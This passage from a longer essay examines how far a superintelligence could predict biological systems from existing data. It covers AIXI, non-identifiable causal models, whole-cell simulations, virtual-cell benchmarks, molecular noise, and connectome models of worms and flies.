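Here $q$ is a program that might be the agent's environment, $w_q$ is its current weight, and $V_q(\pi)$ is the total reward the plan would earn there. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. Even AIXI, the theoretical ideal of intelligence, runs experiments whenever it expects the knowledge to increase its reward later.

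No computer can carry out either method exactly. Some programs reproduce part of the data and then run forever without producing another bit, and Turing's proof implies that no general test can identify them all. A cruder version could limit the length and running time of the programs. But there are about $3 \times 10^{150}$ programs of 500 bits, far more than an Earth-sized computer working at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang could have tried. A real superintelligence would have to search without trying every program, and might miss the right one.

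A reasoner can have all the necessary data and still lack the computing power to use them, as with encrypted text. *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* tested inference from data on a small scale by asking readers to find the short program that had generated a file. Readers had solved an earlier puzzle of this kind in two days because each number in it was a simple function of one or two earlier numbers. The new program was about as short but took nearly ten minutes to run, and its creator expected no one to find it.

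These limits on prediction are probably far above human ability. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) points out that such limits can exist even if people are not close to reaching them.

### Two models, one set of data

Some questions have no answer in the data at all. Suppose that a lake's managers have counted an alga and a bacterium in thousands of water samples. Let $y$ be the amount of the alga and $x$ the amount of the bacterium, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The two rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Perhaps the bacterium supplies a vitamin that the alga needs (model A), or perhaps the bacterium lives on sugar that the alga leaks (model B):

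$$\text{A:}\quad y = 0.8x + 0.6u \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad x = 0.8y + 0.6v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ stand for all other influences and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If everything follows the usual bell curve, both models give exactly the same probability to every possible set of samples $D$. Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between them where they started:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 1 \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

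Now the managers treat the lake with an antibiotic that holds the bacterium two standard deviations below its average. Model A predicts that the alga will fall by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ standard deviations on average, while Model B predicts that it won't change. Another million samples of the untreated lake would not help to choose between the models, even with Solomonoff induction. Statisticians say that the direction of the effect is *not identifiable* from these data.

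Other data might show whether the alga depends on the bacterium for the vitamin. The alga's genome may show that it cannot make the vitamin itself, or daily samples may show which species increases first. A superintelligence would be much better than people at finding such clues in existing records. If the records contain none, someone has to grow the alga in a flask without the bacterium. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems that learn from recordings of other agents have a related problem, because the recordings can lack the causal information the systems need to make their own decisions.

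Biological models often have a milder form of this problem, because the data barely constrain many of their parameters. Take an enzyme that processes a substance at concentration $S$. A standard formula for its speed is

$$v = \frac{VS}{K+S}$$

where $V$ is the top speed and $K$ is the concentration at which the enzyme reaches half of it. Suppose one model sets $V = 10$ and $K = 100$, and another sets $V = 20$ and $K = 200$. At a concentration of 1, the speeds are 0.0990 and 0.0995, a difference that few laboratories could detect. At a concentration of 1,000, they are 9.1 and 16.7. Measurements at low concentrations reveal only the ratio $V/K$, but a drug that raised the concentration a thousandfold would make the separate values matter.

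A cell has thousands of reactions that affect one another, and biologists usually measure only a few substances under a few conditions. In a model fitted to those measurements, an error in one parameter can cancel an error in another. In 2007, Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes in cells and found that in every one, the data fixed some combinations of parameters far more tightly than others. Such a model can still predict well when the answer depends only on the tightly fixed combinations. Its predictions are least reliable for interventions that push the cell into conditions unlike those measured.

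### Details that no theory supplies

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Irreducible Detail* that even a deep theory would not make such measurements unnecessary, because some of the best existing theories imply limits on what any simple general theory could predict. Thermodynamics implies that the exact state of a high-entropy system is hard to learn. Evolutionary theory implies that the features of a species fit those of its neighbours, so a biologist must know many features to predict one. Financial theory suggests that few traders can often predict the price of a particular asset, because the ability would be worth so much.

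These examples differ in strength. The thermodynamic requirement is the same for everyone, but the argument about markets depends on traders competing with others of similar ability, and a superintelligence might have no equals. Hanson also rules out only general methods of prediction that need few resources. An agent with enough sensors and memory could collect the details of an ecosystem one by one, but this would take substantial resources.

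In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He says the limits on their work would include the speed of the outside world, missing data and systems too complex or chaotic to predict. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and greater intelligence would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

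All three obstacles affect biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and animal experiments can take months. Biologists have a lot of data, but little that isolates one effect from the thousands of other things happening in a cell. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Amodei is still optimistic, because he expects AI to run experiments and invent new instruments as well as analyse data. He guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He also guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as evidence. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The example supports his view that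 people overlook what they could infer from existing data. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, since biologists still had to make the tool work in living cells.

### Fewer and better experiments

A better reasoner can also learn more from each experiment. Suppose that one of 1,024 chemicals in a lake is killing an alga. Testing them one at a time would take about 512 tests on average. A better experimenter gives each chemical a ten-digit binary number and prepares ten flasks of algae. The first flask gets every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second gets every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. The flasks in which the algae die show which digits of the poison's number are 1. All ten tests can run at once, so finding the answer takes no longer than a single test. But no plan can guarantee an answer with nine flasks, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible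 patterns.

The best recent evidence that AI can choose experiments well comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same research problems and computing budgets. A separate program wrote the code, so the test measured how well each model designed experiments and drew conclusions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the experts, and the models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025. However, the eight problems were easy to check and needed only one processor, and the models improved their results mostly by tuning existing ideas. Experiments on a computer also avoid most of the delays that Amodei describes.

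In laboratories, AI-chosen experiments have been less efficient. The trick with the ten flasks fails if two chemicals that are harmless alone are poisonous together, and a project by Google and the company Molecule.one had a similar problem. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* (2026), their AI system took three days to propose a new reaction and write a detailed plan, and a robotic laboratory then ran 384 experiments. The intended reaction almost never happened. Chemists found that two ingredients in nearly all of the mixtures were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without one of the two had worked. With a replacement for that ingredient, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded in the next round, and six of seven in the last.

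The whole project took a month, which is fast for chemistry, but a plan that had to work the first time would have failed. A superintelligence might have known about the incompatibility if someone had recorded it or if a computer could calculate it from the chemistry. Otherwise, the only way to discover it was to test the mixtures.

Robots can shorten each round of experiments when the material reacts quickly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When the Laboratory Chooses Its Next Experiment* (2026, in Arabic) describes a system called PoLARIS that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny droplets, measures them and uses each result to choose the next recipe. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours.

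Experiments on living things are slower. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system searched about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology and combined the patterns it found with laboratory measurements. This produced 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers tested hypotheses about five of the amino acids. The robots still had to grow the yeast, and people did some of the physical work. One new finding was that a substance called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

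*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical research with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer immediately and at almost no cost. An AI can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so an AI that proposes a thousand times as many ideas may just add to the number waiting to be tested.

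### What the lake would still have to reveal

A superintelligence could learn a lot from existing data about the engineered alga that a regulator might allow into a lake. It could combine the alga's genome with every published study of similar species, reject the models that conflict with any of them, and find the few predictions on which the remaining models differ. Astronomers can't experiment on distant stars, but they work out what the stars are made of in a similar way, by comparing starlight with the light from gases in laboratories on Earth.

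A superintelligence would need samples to learn facts that nobody has recorded, such as how many grazers survived the winter. It could choose the best places to take them, and with good equipment the sampling might take days. If the remaining models made different predictions about what the alga does when it meets those grazers, and no earlier study settled the question, someone would have to put the alga and the grazers together in a tank. The superintelligence could design fifty such tests to run at the same time, but each would last as long as the algae took to grow.

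Slow effects, such as the delayed spread that worried Eckerstorfer and colleagues, are the hardest to learn about. Researchers can imitate several winters in a few months by changing the light and temperature in a laboratory, which saves time if those are the conditions that matter. Someone may have to watch a real lake for several years to find out whether they are.

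## Could a single cell be simulated well enough to predict it?

A regulator could skip some of the tank tests if a computer could predict how the alga's cells would respond to cold, starvation or an added gene. Drug companies would like the same for human cells. Researchers are trying two approaches. For a *mechanistic whole-cell model*, they write down the chemical reactions inside a cell, and a computer calculates how they proceed together. A learned model, often called a *virtual cell*, is a neural network that finds patterns in measurements of real cells, so nobody has to specify the reactions.

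### From a parasite to *E. coli*

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, modelled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human genital tract with only 525 genes. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down proteins, and used whatever mathematics suited each one. The model treats the processes as independent within each one-second step. The program calculates what each process would change, starting from the same description of the cell, which includes the count of every type of molecule. It then updates the description and repeats the step thousands of times, until the cell divides. Simulating one division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*.

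The model needed more than 1,900 measured values, such as reaction speeds, from over 900 publications. Some of the measurements contradicted one another. The reported amount of DNA in each cell, for example, was less than a third of the mass of the bacterium's own chromosome. Karr and colleagues also checked the model against data they had not used to build it. The simulated concentrations were within a factor of ten of those measured in *E. coli* for every small molecule in one data set and for 70% in another. Errors close to tenfold would be too large for most plans to alter a cell.

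In *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (2020), Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues described a model of *E. coli* that covers 1,214 genes, 43% of those with well-documented functions. All of its roughly 19,000 parameter values came from *E. coli*, whereas only 27.5% of those in the earlier *M. genitalium* model came from that species. But the *E. coli* values were inconsistent with one another, and the simulated cells took 125 minutes to double, while real ones took 44.

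To find the cause, the researchers ran 20,000 ten-second simulations, each time multiplying or dividing a random tenth of the values by five. The main fault was that the simulated cell made too few ribosomes, which build proteins, and too few RNA polymerases, which copy genes into RNA. Because the researchers adjusted the production of both until the cell grew at the measured speed, the corrected doubling time is a fitted value and provides little evidence that the model can make accurate predictions. The model later predicted the results of new experiments on how long certain proteins last, which is better evidence.

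Choi and Covert (2023), in *Whole-cell modeling of E. coli confirms that in vitro tRNA aminoacylation measurements*, found a similar conflict for the enzymes that attach amino acids to tRNAs, the molecules that carry them to the ribosomes. When these enzymes worked at the speeds biochemists had measured in test tubes, the simulated cell could not maintain its proteins. The speeds that would maintain them averaged 7.6 times higher.

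A superintelligence could probably search the whole literature of cell biology for such contradictions, because finding them takes no new laboratory work. Where several corrections would each resolve a contradiction, it would still need experiments to choose between them.

### The minimal cell

The most detailed simulations are of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made by removing genes it could live without in the laboratory. It has 493 genes, about a tenth as many as *E. coli*. Even so, the functions of 87 of its 452 protein-coding genes are unclear.

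In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues simulated most of a minimal cell's life, treating its chemicals as evenly mixed. Simulating one cell cycle took about four hours of computing. The simulated cells doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average, while the measured doubling time of real cells was 105 minutes. Of 207 simulated cells, 33 stopped growing because they ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar. These cells recovered when the researchers restored, in the simulation, one of the genes that had been deleted from the minimal cell. The researchers had not yet tested this prediction on real cells.

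*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which adds space. It follows the complete cell cycle in three dimensions, including how the chromosome is copied and separated, the membrane grows and the cell divides in two. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days on two graphics processors, one of which handles only the copying of the chromosome. The simulation therefore runs about 80 times slower than the cell. The team simulated 50 cells, using about 15,000 processor-hours, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*.

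The amount of computation is manageable because the model leaves out individual atoms. Two such processors can perform at most about $10^{20}$ operations in six days, while following every atom of an *E. coli* cell between divisions would take around $10^{33}$. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) outlines a much finer model of the minimal cell, in which each particle stands for a few atoms.

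The simulated cells divided, on average, within two minutes of the measured time. The model also reproduces measurements of how long RNA copies last, how many ribosomes the cell has and how its proteins are distributed. Another check compares the number of copies of two places on the chromosome: the one where DNA copying starts and the one where it ends. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, report that copying starts at about minute 5 and finishes by minute 50. A simulated cell therefore has one copy of the starting place for 5 minutes and two for the other 100. It has one copy of the end place for 50 minutes and two for 55. The ratio of the averages is

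$$\frac{5\times 1 + 100\times 2}{50\times 1 + 55\times 2} = \frac{205}{160} \approx 1.28$$

DNA sequencing gave a ratio of about 1.2. The agreement is weaker than it appears, because this calculation treats cells of every age as equally common. A growing culture contains more young cells than old ones, and accounting for that raises the calculated ratio to about 1.35. The measurement may also be unreliable, since a different laboratory method gave a ratio above three in 2022.

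Many of the numbers that went into the two models came from other organisms or from fitting:

| Input | Model | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Most reaction speeds | 2022 | Measurements in related organisms |
| Starting amounts of small molecules | 2022 | Mostly scaled from *E. coli* |
| Copies of the enzyme that limits sugar use | 2022 | Raised from the measured 227 to 775, based on *E. coli* |
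| Speed of DNA copying | 2026 | A measurement in another *Mycoplasma* |
| Growth of the cell's surface | 2026 | Constrained by microscope images |
| Force that pulls the two chromosomes apart | 2026 | Invented (about 12 trillionths of a newton) |

The invented force replaces a process that biologists do not fully understand. Maytin and colleagues tried to do without the force in a simpler simulation of the chromosome alone. In real cells, protein complexes called SMC pull the DNA into loops. If $N$ complexes each pull in $v$ letters of DNA per second and stay attached for $\tau$ seconds, the share of a chromosome of length $L$ that is in loops is roughly $Nv\tau/L$. With 20 complexes, 500 letters a second and 50 seconds, this is $500{,}000/543{,}379$, or 0.92. The two chromosomes separated by themselves in that case and in nearly all cases where this estimate was above 1.

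But the simulated DNA clumped together more than real DNA does. To spread it out, the researchers repeatedly swelled the strands to three times their normal thickness. They acknowledge that this may compensate for physics missing from the simulation, perhaps the electrical repulsion between strands.

The 2026 model shows that biologists know most of what they need to explain how a very simple cell lives in one laboratory medium. It is weaker evidence that they could predict something new, because the team repeatedly refined the simulation using experiments. A harder test would be to change many genes in the model, publish the predicted effects, and then build the cells. Karr and colleagues began this kind of test in 2012 by simulating cells that each lacked one gene and measuring the growth of real mutants. For more complicated organisms, missing facts are a bigger obstacle than computing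 time. Even in *E. coli*, probably the best-studied bacterium, 38% of the genes had unclear functions in a 2019 count.

### Virtual cells

A learned model might get around those missing facts. Instruments can now count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in a single cell, which shows how active each gene is. Biologists can use CRISPR to turn one gene up or down and see how the activity of all the others changes. The virtual cell must predict that change for a gene that no one altered in the training data. This response prediction is useful because many drugs work by blocking the product of a single gene.

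*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported success at this in 2023. GEARS is a neural network. Its developers trained it on experiments that altered 1,092 genes in one human cell line and 1,543 in another, leaving some genes out for testing. It also uses records of which genes have related functions. It predicted the results better than CPA, an earlier neural network, and better than assuming that nothing changes. Other groups built *foundation models*, large networks that first learn general patterns from millions of cells and then adapt to a particular task.

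Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models, GEARS and CPA with much simpler methods. They began with experiments in which biologists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The simple method for a pair adds the effects of its two genes:

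$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the activity levels after changing each gene alone, and $y_0$ is the level in unaltered cells. All seven networks had larger errors than this sum, even though they had trained on half of the pairs and the sum uses no data from pairs.

Adding works because the combined effect of two genes rarely differs clearly from the sum of their separate effects. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the researchers found a clear difference in 5,035, or about 4%. Biologists would most want a model for those cases, but the networks were no better at finding them than the assumption that nothing changes.

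For single genes missing from the training data, the researchers used two other simple methods. One always predicts the average result of all the training experiments. The other is a linear model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{Y}} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{P}^{T} + \mathbf{b}$$

Each measured gene has a list of ten numbers in $\mathbf{G}$, and each altered gene has another list of ten in $\mathbf{P}$. The table $\mathbf{W}$ sets how the two lists combine, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the average result. Once the lists are fixed, the model only has to learn the 100 numbers in $\mathbf{W}$. None of the networks tested on this task consistently beat either method.

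The best predictions came from a linear model that took its lists for the altered genes from experiments on a different cell line. Lists from foundation models, which had learned mostly from unaltered cells, helped much less. This fits the example of the alga and the bacterium, where more samples of an undisturbed lake could not show what an intervention would do. But the test was also easier, because biologists had already altered many of the same genes in the other cell line.

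Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which can behave unusually, but other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, also reported a simple method that outperformed the leading networks. *Systema*, a benchmark from the same year, found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT on ten datasets.

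### How to score a virtual cell

Averages do well partly because many gene changes affect cells in similar ways. Damaging any one of hundreds of essential genes, for instance, slows growth. Suppose that every change moves the cell's gene activity by a shared amount of size 3, plus an amount of size 1 that is specific to the gene and points in an unrelated direction. A forecaster who always predicts the shared part will get a correlation with the real change of about

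$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.95$$

without knowing anything about the gene in question. Now suppose a network gets the specific part in exactly the right direction but makes it three times too large. Its error is 2, twice the error of the average. Yet a biologist could use its predictions to work out which gene someone had altered, and could learn nothing of the kind from the average.

So the ranking of the methods depends on the measure used. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, reports that foundation models do better on some measures in several newer benchmarks, and says "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. A company looking for the genes that respond most to a drug needs the genes ranked correctly, while someone calculating a dose also needs the size of the response.

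Benchmarks have become more demanding in 2026. *Lingshu-Cell* (2026) uses seven measures, some of which test accuracy across all genes and others whether a model identifies the genes that respond. *VCBench* (2026) tests six predictors and three simple methods on cell lines, donors, gene changes and drugs that were absent from training. It also measures how closely each new cell line or donor resembles those in the training data, because a close match would make the test easier.

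Simple methods remain hard to beat. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported the result in its title on four datasets, for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a familiar stimulus. Developers of new networks still use averages as a baseline, as in *MRFlow* (October 2026) and *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026). *MRFlow*'s comparison gives no margin of error for the random choices made in training, so a small lead could be luck.

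This record does not establish a limit on what intelligence could achieve. The networks learned mainly from tables of gene activity, whereas a superintelligence could also use everything biologists have written about each gene and choose which genes to alter next.

### Why identical cells differ

Even a perfect model could not predict everything about a particular cell, because some of its molecules are present in very small numbers. Suppose a cell makes a protein at random moments, at an average rate of $k$ copies a minute, and each copy has a fixed chance $\gamma$ of disappearing in any minute. The number of copies settles around $m = k/\gamma$, and the probability of finding exactly $n$ follows the *Poisson distribution*:

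$$P(n) = \frac{m^n e^{-m}}{n!}$$

The standard deviation of this distribution is $\sqrt{m}$, so the typical variation relative to the average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}}{m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If cells have an average of 10 copies of a molecule, the standard deviation is about 32% of that average. About 7% of cells will have five copies or fewer and 8% will have fifteen or more, even if their genes and surroundings are identical. With an average of 10,000 copies, the standard deviation is only 1% of the average.

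The number of copies of a real protein often varies more than this, because one RNA copy of a gene can produce several proteins before it breaks down. If each RNA copy yields $b$ proteins on average, a standard model gives a variance of $m(1+b)$ instead of $m$. In the 2022 simulations of the minimal cell, $b$ was about four. For a protein with an average of 10 copies, the standard deviation would then be $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, which is 71% of the average.

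Cell division adds more randomness. In the 2026 simulations, each molecule had about an even chance of ending up in either daughter cell, according to ScienceBlog. If a cell has three copies of a molecule when it divides, there is a one in four chance that all three go to the same daughter.

As with air, no forecaster could get around this by tracking every molecule. It could still count the copies of a protein in a living cell under a microscope and use the result for a while. If the protein disappears only through dilution as the cell grows, half of any surplus over the average remains after one division and about 3% after five.

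### When the noise averages out

For many purposes, the noise doesn't matter. A million cells averaging 10 copies each contain 10 million copies in total, give or take about 0.03%. A company growing bacteria in a tank to make insulin needs to predict only the total.

Noise can also average out within a single cell. Among the minimal cells simulated in 2022, DNA copying started anywhere from minute 3 to minute 36. But the cell surface, whose growth depends on thousands of separate events, always took between 88 and 112 minutes to double. In the *M. genitalium* model, the time before copying began varied by 64% between cells, but the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9%, partly because cells that started late copied their DNA faster.

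The noise does matter when a cell amplifies a small difference. When a virus called lambda infects *E. coli*, either the virus multiplies and bursts the cell within about an hour, or its DNA joins the bacterium's chromosome and stays dormant, sometimes for many generations. Two viral proteins that block each other's production help determine the outcome. A few extra copies of one early on can shut the other down, so the difference grows instead of averaging out. If 30% of infections go dormant, a forecaster can predict the share in a million infected cells to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but can only give odds for a single cell.

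Some of this apparent randomness has turned out to come from unmeasured differences between cells. In 2008, François St-Pierre and Drew Endy found that the virus is more likely to go dormant in smaller cells, so measuring a cell first makes the outcome easier to predict. No one knows how much better the predictions could get.

A single cell's fate can also affect a whole population. Suppose that one engineered alga cell reaches a lake, and that it and each of its descendants has a 60% chance of dividing before it dies. The chance $q$ that the whole line eventually dies out satisfies

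$$q = 0.4 + 0.6q^2$$

because either the first cell dies or it divides and both daughters' lines die out. The solution is $q = 2/3$. No model of the cell, however accurate, could say whether this particular arrival will succeed. If twenty cells arrive, the chance that every line dies out is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%, and the forecast becomes nearly certain. The same arithmetic applies to a single mutant bacterium that resists an antibiotic.

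### Which predictions look reachable

Average growth and chemistry seem predictable for simple, well-studied microbes in conditions close to those biologists have measured. The minimal-cell model already comes close to predicting them for one organism, and the remaining gaps are mostly due to missing measurements.

Predicting how a cell responds to a new gene change or drug is harder, but the obstacles are also mainly gaps in knowledge. Laboratories can alter each of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes in turn, though they would have to repeat this for every type of cell that matters. They cannot test all 200 million pairs of genes. If the 4% figure holds more widely, adding the separate effects of two changes would predict most of what they do together, but a superintelligence would need to understand the mechanisms, or run well-chosen experiments, to find the exceptions. Someone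 planning to alter cells without any testing would be relying on their changes not including an important exception.

For a single cell, the exact number of copies of a rare protein and the outcome of a finely balanced infection will remain predictable only as probabilities. A planner can often work around this by using many cells, or by checking the result and trying again.

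## Could a whole animal and its brain be predicted?

An animal contains many kinds of cell, and its brain keeps changing how it reacts to the world. The easiest animal to start with is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of the connections between those neurons (a *connectome*) in 1986. In 2011, David Dalrymple, who was working on a simulation of the worm's brain, wrote that it would be extremely surprising if simulating it were still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) reports that the problem was still open, and that a lack of data had slowed OpenWorm, a long-running project to build a virtual worm.

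### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

A connectome shows which neurons touch and at how many *synapses*, the contacts where signals pass. It doesn't show how strong a connection is, and it often doesn't show whether the connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*. They altered worms so that a pulse of light would activate a chosen neuron and active neurons would glow. They held 113 worms still under a microscope, activated one neuron after another and watched the rest. They tested 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In about 6% of the tested pairs, the second neuron responded reliably to the first. Even among pairs that share a synapse, only about half met this strict standard, according to the neuroscience news site The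 Transmitter.

The researchers also simulated the worm's nervous system from its connectome and compared the simulated responses with the real ones. The simulation's $R^2$ score was below zero, so predicting the average measured response for every pair would have been more accurate.

Part of the problem was the unknown strengths and signs. A neuron called AFD should inhibit its neighbour AIY, judging by AFD's genes, but it excites AIY. When the researchers let a computer choose the strengths and signs that fitted best, the agreement improved but was still poor. Neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. Activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the wiring diagram, it should barely affect. Those responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that cannot release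 most neuropeptides.

The worm's internal state also matters. The same stimulus could excite a neuron one time and inhibit it or have no effect the next. Randi and colleagues did not identify the causes but suspect recent activity, chemical signals and differences between individual worms.

The wiring did prove useful in later work by the same laboratory, which trained a model on part of these recordings and let signals travel only along the connections in the connectome. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that this model could predict the rest of the recordings, including responses between neurons that share no synapse. Models with a scrambled connectome, or none, did poorly. But the model needed recordings in which someone had activated neurons in living worms. A superintelligence with only the 1986 map would have been in the same position as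 the lake managers who could not tell whether the alga depended on the bacterium.

Other models connect neurons to movement. Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, describe a worm's posture by a few numbers $\theta$, such as how tightly the body curves. The worm is always in one of four states $z$: crawling forwards, reversing, or turning to one side or the other. Within each state,

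$$d\theta = f_z(\theta)\,dt + \Sigma_z^{1/2}\,dW$$

Here $f_z$ is the regular rhythm of that behaviour, and the last term adds random pushes to represent everything the researchers could not measure. The worm switches between states at random, at rates estimated from recordings. For example, if it stops crawling forwards at a rate of 0.1 per second, the chance that it will keep going for at least $t$ seconds is $e^{-0.1t}$, or 37% for ten seconds.

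The model reproduces the recorded patterns of movement when given the activity of 12 neurons. Without new recordings, it can give only the probability of the next turn. Cohen and Dunkel also ran it in reverse to find patterns of neural activity that should steer a worm along a chosen path, but they have not yet tried them on living worms.

### What the fruit fly models got right

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and biologists know what many of them do. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned its connectome into a simulation. Each neuron has a voltage $v$, which rises with its input $g$ and leaks back towards a resting value $v_0$:

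$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

In the model Shiu's group used, a neuron fires when its voltage rises from −52 to −45 millivolts. Each of its synapses then raises or lowers the next neuron's input by 0.275 millivolts. With the model's time constants ($\tau_m$ = 20 and $\tau_s$ = 5 milliseconds), about 160 synapses have to raise a resting neuron's input at once to make it fire.

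Every neuron follows this rule with the same numbers, so neurons differ only in their connections. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) write in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that the simulation predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and that experiments confirmed most of these predictions. Shiu's group had chosen the synapse strength to make sugar activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, so only that response was built in.

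Minnick and colleagues applied the same rule to a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They wrote down what would count as success, then tested 15 pathways with known functions, and seven passed. In general, a signal got through if the pathway supplied at least 2% of its target's input.

The failures show what the connectome leaves out. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron, because the connectome doesn't record the electrical connection that the two also have in real flies. In the simulation, each odour activated 68% of the cells in the part of the brain that learns about smells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone.

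### Simulated flies with bodies

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, connected two complete connectomes, one from a female fly and one from a male, to simulated bodies. These are the results without added controllers for walking or flight:

| Behaviour | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the proboscis when sugar touches the mouthparts | Yes | Yes |
| Resists a push on a leg | Yes, weakly | Yes |
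| Signals take-off when a dark disc looms | No | Yes |
| Holds its body up | No | No |
| Walks on six legs | No | No |
| Stays upright in the air | No | No |

Some differences between the two came from gaps in the data, and others from real differences in wiring. With only one animal of each sex, no one can tell whether the wiring differences are related to sex.

Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers to make the insect walk or fly, and the simulated brain could then steer them. Such additions can make a simulation look better than it is. In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The claim got millions of views, according to Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on brain emulation. The company's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then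 eating.

Eon explains in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the brain was Shiu's model and that the walking came from existing controllers trained to imitate real flies. The team chose by hand how a few of the brain's output neurons would steer those controllers. It calls the fly's vision "somewhat 'decorative'", because what the fly sees has little effect on what it does. The fly has no hunger and cannot learn. Eon demonstrated that simulated taste and touch signals can pass through the real wiring to suitable output neurons, which then switch on ready-made movements. Shiu's group had already shown, without a body, that such signals reach suitable output neurons.

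Two weeks later, other researchers used a network based on a worm's connectome to move a virtual fly's body (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). They had trained the connection between the network and the body to imitate real flies. Lifelike walking is therefore poor evidence that the simulated brain is right.

A similar problem affected a more careful experiment. In a virtual arena, the fly built by Minnick and colleagues found 95% of the odour sources, while one with shuffled connections found 18%. But a hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network supplied only one number, which set how strongly the fly turned towards the smell. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the simulation and fixed that number at 1. Of 32 sources, flies with the real network then found 23.5 on average, flies with a shuffled one 22.9, and flies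 without the smell-learning centre 24.8. So the rule was steering the flies to the sources, and Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

### Identical animals with different lives

A perfect model of one worm would not fit another exactly. The 113 worms in the signalling experiment were genetically identical, but activating the same neuron in different worms could produce responses in different places. Genetically identical worms also age differently. Even with the same food and temperature, some die after about ten days and others live for thirty.

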